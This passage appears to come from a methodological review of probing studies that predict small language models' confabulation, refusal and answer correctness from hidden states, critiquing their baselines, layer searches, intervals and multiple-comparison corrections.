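Even a well-built baseline can omit the most important covariate. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied how small models respond to questions they can't answer. They may refuse or *confabulate*, which means confidently giving a wrong answer. Kazei wrote a benchmark of 784 questions and trained probes on the activation at the last token of each question, recorded before the model started its response.

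The study compares each probe with the best of four baselines built from the question: its words, simple numerical features, its subject area and its expected difficulty. Scores are accuracies rather than AUROCs. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 points better than the best baseline at predicting whether an answer would be correct. It was 3.0 points better on questions about events before the model's training cutoff, but 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions among them. The standard deviation between folds was 3.1 to 6.3 points, so none of these margins is good evidence of a difference.

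The probe did better at separating refusals from wrong answers, with a margin of 7.4 points and a standard deviation of only 1.9 between folds. For another model, Gemma 2 2B, the margin was 16.3 points. Kazei concludes that the hidden state contains information about the choice between refusing and confabulating beyond what the question provides.

These margins also come from baselined probing, so a negative margin does not show that the hidden state adds nothing. More importantly, none of the four baselines uses the model's output. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the direction the probe learned corresponds to the word "as" and its variants. The first word of the response, or its probability, might therefore predict refusals as well as the probe.

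Another experiment in the study suggests that it would. Kazei selected 60 questions to test steering. All 30 refusals began with a typical refusal opening, as did about 3 of the 30 wrong answers, so a rule based on the opening alone would be right about 95% of the time on this balanced set. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on wrong answers) was 87.4% on all 549 refusals and wrong answers. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and the list of openings came from the same benchmark, but it makes it unlikely that the hidden state offers a large gain over the first word.

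The same concern applies to the study's largest correctness result. On PopQA, which asks about facts of varying popularity, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the question-only baselines by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei shows that model size does not explain the difference, since the probe for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 5.8 points. But these baselines do not include token confidence. In Li and colleagues' study, adding token scores and consistency to the baseline for a different Llama model cut the gain by nearly three-quarters, so much of the 24.9 points might also disappear with a stronger baseline.

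Kirin also tested a stronger text-based predictor that takes little compute, a language model called DeBERTa fine-tuned on the prompt and the first 48 tokens. On the first set of questions, DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.758 for the probe on hidden states. On the second set, the scores were 0.701 and 0.683. Both differences are too small to show which predictor is better, but the scores suggest that much of the information the probe found is also in the text.

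However, the text reader was less stable than the probe. When Kirin labelled the first set by the first answer in each response instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe rose slightly to 0.777. Fine-tuning a large network on a few hundred questions can fail, and a researcher who tried only one text reader might wrongly conclude from such a result that the text was uninformative.

Covariates taken from the model's finished answers are even better. When the four answers to one of Kirin's questions agree, they are usually right. Once the baseline included this agreement, the length and confidence of the finished answers, and the facts about the question, adding the early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to trust. The probe's remaining advantage is that it is available after 48 tokens, before the model has used the computation for four full answers.

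### Two answers to the same question

Kirin also compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which holds difficulty constant without measuring it. On 73 held-out pairs, the probe gave the right answer the better score 74% of the time, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The baseline of log-probabilities and question features did so 52% of the time.

This is Kirin's strongest evidence that hidden states carry information beyond difficulty, and it did not depend on how the questions were divided into folds. But in 78% of the 237 pairs available from all the data, the conclusion came later in the right answer than in the wrong one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the others, so it may have detected signs that the model was about to answer too soon.

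Those signs are also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on word and character counts picked the right answer in 75% of the held-out pairs, about as often as the probe. So the within-question test rules out question difficulty as the whole explanation, but it does not show that the probe does better than reading the same 48 tokens.

The result also did not clearly repeat elsewhere. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the probe chose correctly in 53% of 253 pairs. On a related version of the model without the last stage of training, it chose correctly in 57% of 102 pairs. Both intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance. The related version often began by generating extra answer options, so the probe may have had little reasoning to detect.

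### Choosing layers and token positions

Li and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, so a search over layers did not inflate their gains. Kirin used layers 24, 36 and 47 because earlier work on the same model used them, and combined them across all four loops instead of picking the best. If that earlier work chose the layers on the same questions, its search still inflates Kirin's gains somewhat.

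Kirin's rule sets the number of tokens without using the labels. The probe reads the longest stretch of reasoning at which at least 75% of the training responses have not yet stated an answer. For the second set of questions, this gave 48 tokens and the gain of 0.053. At other lengths, the gain ranged from 0.018 at 16 tokens to 0.093 at 128. Trying all of these lengths and reporting only the best result would have made the published gain nearly twice as large.

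The physics probe is the clearest case of an uncorrected search. Its AUROC of 0.760 at layer 18 is the best of 28 layers, with a standard error of about 0.042. If all 28 layers were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the best would score about 0.026 too high on average, which is most of the probe's 0.033 lead over the entropy classifier. The true inflation is probably smaller because the early layers are worse, but the lead was not significant even before correction. If the combined model uses the same layer, its gain of 0.067 is also inflated.

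Mishra and colleagues also froze a layer-16 probe and tested it on fifteen families built afterwards. The AUROC was 0.820, higher than in the original data, but the new families contained two types of irrelevant detail, and the probe gave one type much higher scores than the other. Within the two types, the AUROCs were only 0.667 and 0.688, and both figures are weak evidence because there were only five families of one type and ten of the other. A new test set can still overstate a probe's performance when the analysis omits a covariate, here the type of detail, that separates easy comparisons from hard ones.

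Kazei reports the best of 29 layers for each probe and subtracts the best of four baselines. Both scores benefit from a search, but the probe's search is wider, which biases the margin in its favor. Kazei warns that margins within a couple of points of zero carry this bias. The correctness margins of 2.4 and 3.0 points are close to that range. The refusal margins on Qwen and Gemma are well outside it, so the missing output covariates are a more serious objection to them than the choice of layer.

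### Adding latents to a set of other methods

Comparing SAE latents with a baseline that already uses the model's activations is a harder test. Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they trained several ordinary methods, such as logistic regression, on the raw activations, kept the one with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. They then added probes on SAE latents to the set of methods and repeated the selection. The difference between the two test scores measures the gain from having SAE probes available alongside the other methods.

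They tried this with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data, the conditions where they expected latents to help most. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to the set did not consistently improve the results. Some individual wins would be expected by chance. If an SAE probe and another method were equally good, one-sided tests at the 5% level on 113 datasets would put the SAE probe significantly ahead on about six.

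An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so at best they make the activation's information easier for a simple probe to use. Adding methods to the set also makes it more likely that noise in the validation data will lead to a poor choice, as it did for the flexible classifier of Cawley and Talbot. An average change of zero could therefore combine a small benefit on some datasets with a similar loss on others. The average is still a fair measure of practical value, since a user would have to choose between methods in the same way.

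Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for all the tasks, although the best layer varies from task to task. The ordinary probes read that layer too, so a poor choice would have hurt their results as well as those from latents. The choice affects the conclusion only if latents do better, relative to ordinary probes, at other layers. Using one layer also avoided a search that could have inflated the results of either method.

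The study does not test whether activations improve prediction beyond covariates such as length or confidence. A latent could easily do that and still add nothing to a logistic regression on the activation it came from.

### Intervals and the number of comparisons

Li and colleagues computed their intervals with a grouped bootstrap of 20,000 resamples that held the predictions fixed, so the intervals leave out variation from refitting. This omission matters little for the multiple-choice gains over the full baseline, which are more than five standard errors above zero and would pass even a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 latents.

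The recall gains are less robust. Their intervals correspond to z-scores of about 2.7 for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama. Li and colleagues report ten results across different models, tasks and versions of the baseline, and do not correct for them jointly. A one-sided Bonferroni correction for ten tests requires a z-score of 2.58. The Qwen result narrowly passes, and the Llama result may or may not, depending on rounding. If refitting added 10% to the standard errors, both would fall below the threshold.

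A numerical fault in the covariates had an effect almost as large as the smaller of these gains. For nearly all of Qwen's recall responses, the software had dropped invalid log-probabilities when computing the token scores. After Li and colleagues rebuilt these covariates, the gain rose from 0.0016 to 0.0028. Both intervals exclude zero, but neither accounts for data-processing errors.

Kirin measured one source of variation that a bootstrap with fixed predictions omits. Its analysis plan fixed the main analysis of the second set in advance, but did not specify how the software that divides the questions into folds should break ties between groups of equal size. Over 31 random orders, the gain on this set ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them. The differences are small compared with the standard error of about 0.03, but the result was so close to the threshold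 that they determined whether it was significant.

Many of Kirin's other results are less protected against chance findings. The first difficulty check, the timing analysis and the comparisons with text readers all came after the main results, as the study states. They help explain what the probe might detect, but their intervals do not account for Kirin's other checks.

The physics study's bootstrap resamples whole families, but the families are not fully independent. In 71% of cases, a held-out family shared a cluster of similar templates with families in the training data. The probe may therefore have learned which templates are sensitive, and the interval is probably too narrow for a claim about new kinds of problem. When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics, the AUROC was 0.750, which was not significantly different from the result with shuffled labels in a permutation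 test (*p* = 0.368).

The study also compared eight predictors that use no hidden states and many versions of the probe. The gain of 0.067 would not be significant after correcting for even two tests, since its interval already includes zero. With a standard error of 0.035, the true gain would have to be about 0.087 for a one-sided test to detect it 80% of the time, so the study was too small to confirm a gain of 0.067.

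For each of 14 combinations of model, dataset and outcome, Kazei draws 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of each class and reports the smallest and largest margin. Kazei notes that this range is not a confidence interval, because all the subsamples come from the same questions. The range excludes zero in 10 of the 14 combinations, without correction for multiple comparisons. When Kazei resamples the questions instead, two of those 10 margins are consistent with zero.

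### The five studies side by side

The studies used different outcomes and scores, so the gains in this table are not directly comparable. Kazei's figures are for Qwen3-1.7B. Neither these figures nor the results for SAE latents measure a gain over covariates in the same sense as the other three.

| Study | Result | Baseline | Choice of layer or latent | Missing from the interval | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
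| Li and colleagues | 0.0016 to 0.0596 AUROC; the largest fell to 0.0387 | Five groups of covariates, including token scores and repeated answers | Layer fixed at 0.7 of depth | Refitting the models | Ten main results, no joint correction |
| Kirin | 0.053 AUROC (−0.006 to 0.109) | Token log-probabilities and six facts about the question | Layers inherited from earlier work | Refitting, including the division into folds | One planned main test on this set, many later checks |
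| Mishra and colleagues | 0.067 AUROC (−0.001 to 0.137) | Nine measurements, but weaker than entropy alone | Best of 28 layers | The search over layers and shared templates | Eight other predictors and many versions of the probe |
| Kazei | 2.4 points of accuracy for correctness, 7.4 for refusal | The question only, with nothing from the model's output | Best of 29 layers | New questions, in the ranges from subsamples | 14 combinations, uncorrected |
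| Kantamneni and colleagues | No consistent gain from SAE probes | Ordinary probes on the same activations | One layer for all tasks, methods chosen on validation data | Results at other layers | 113 datasets |
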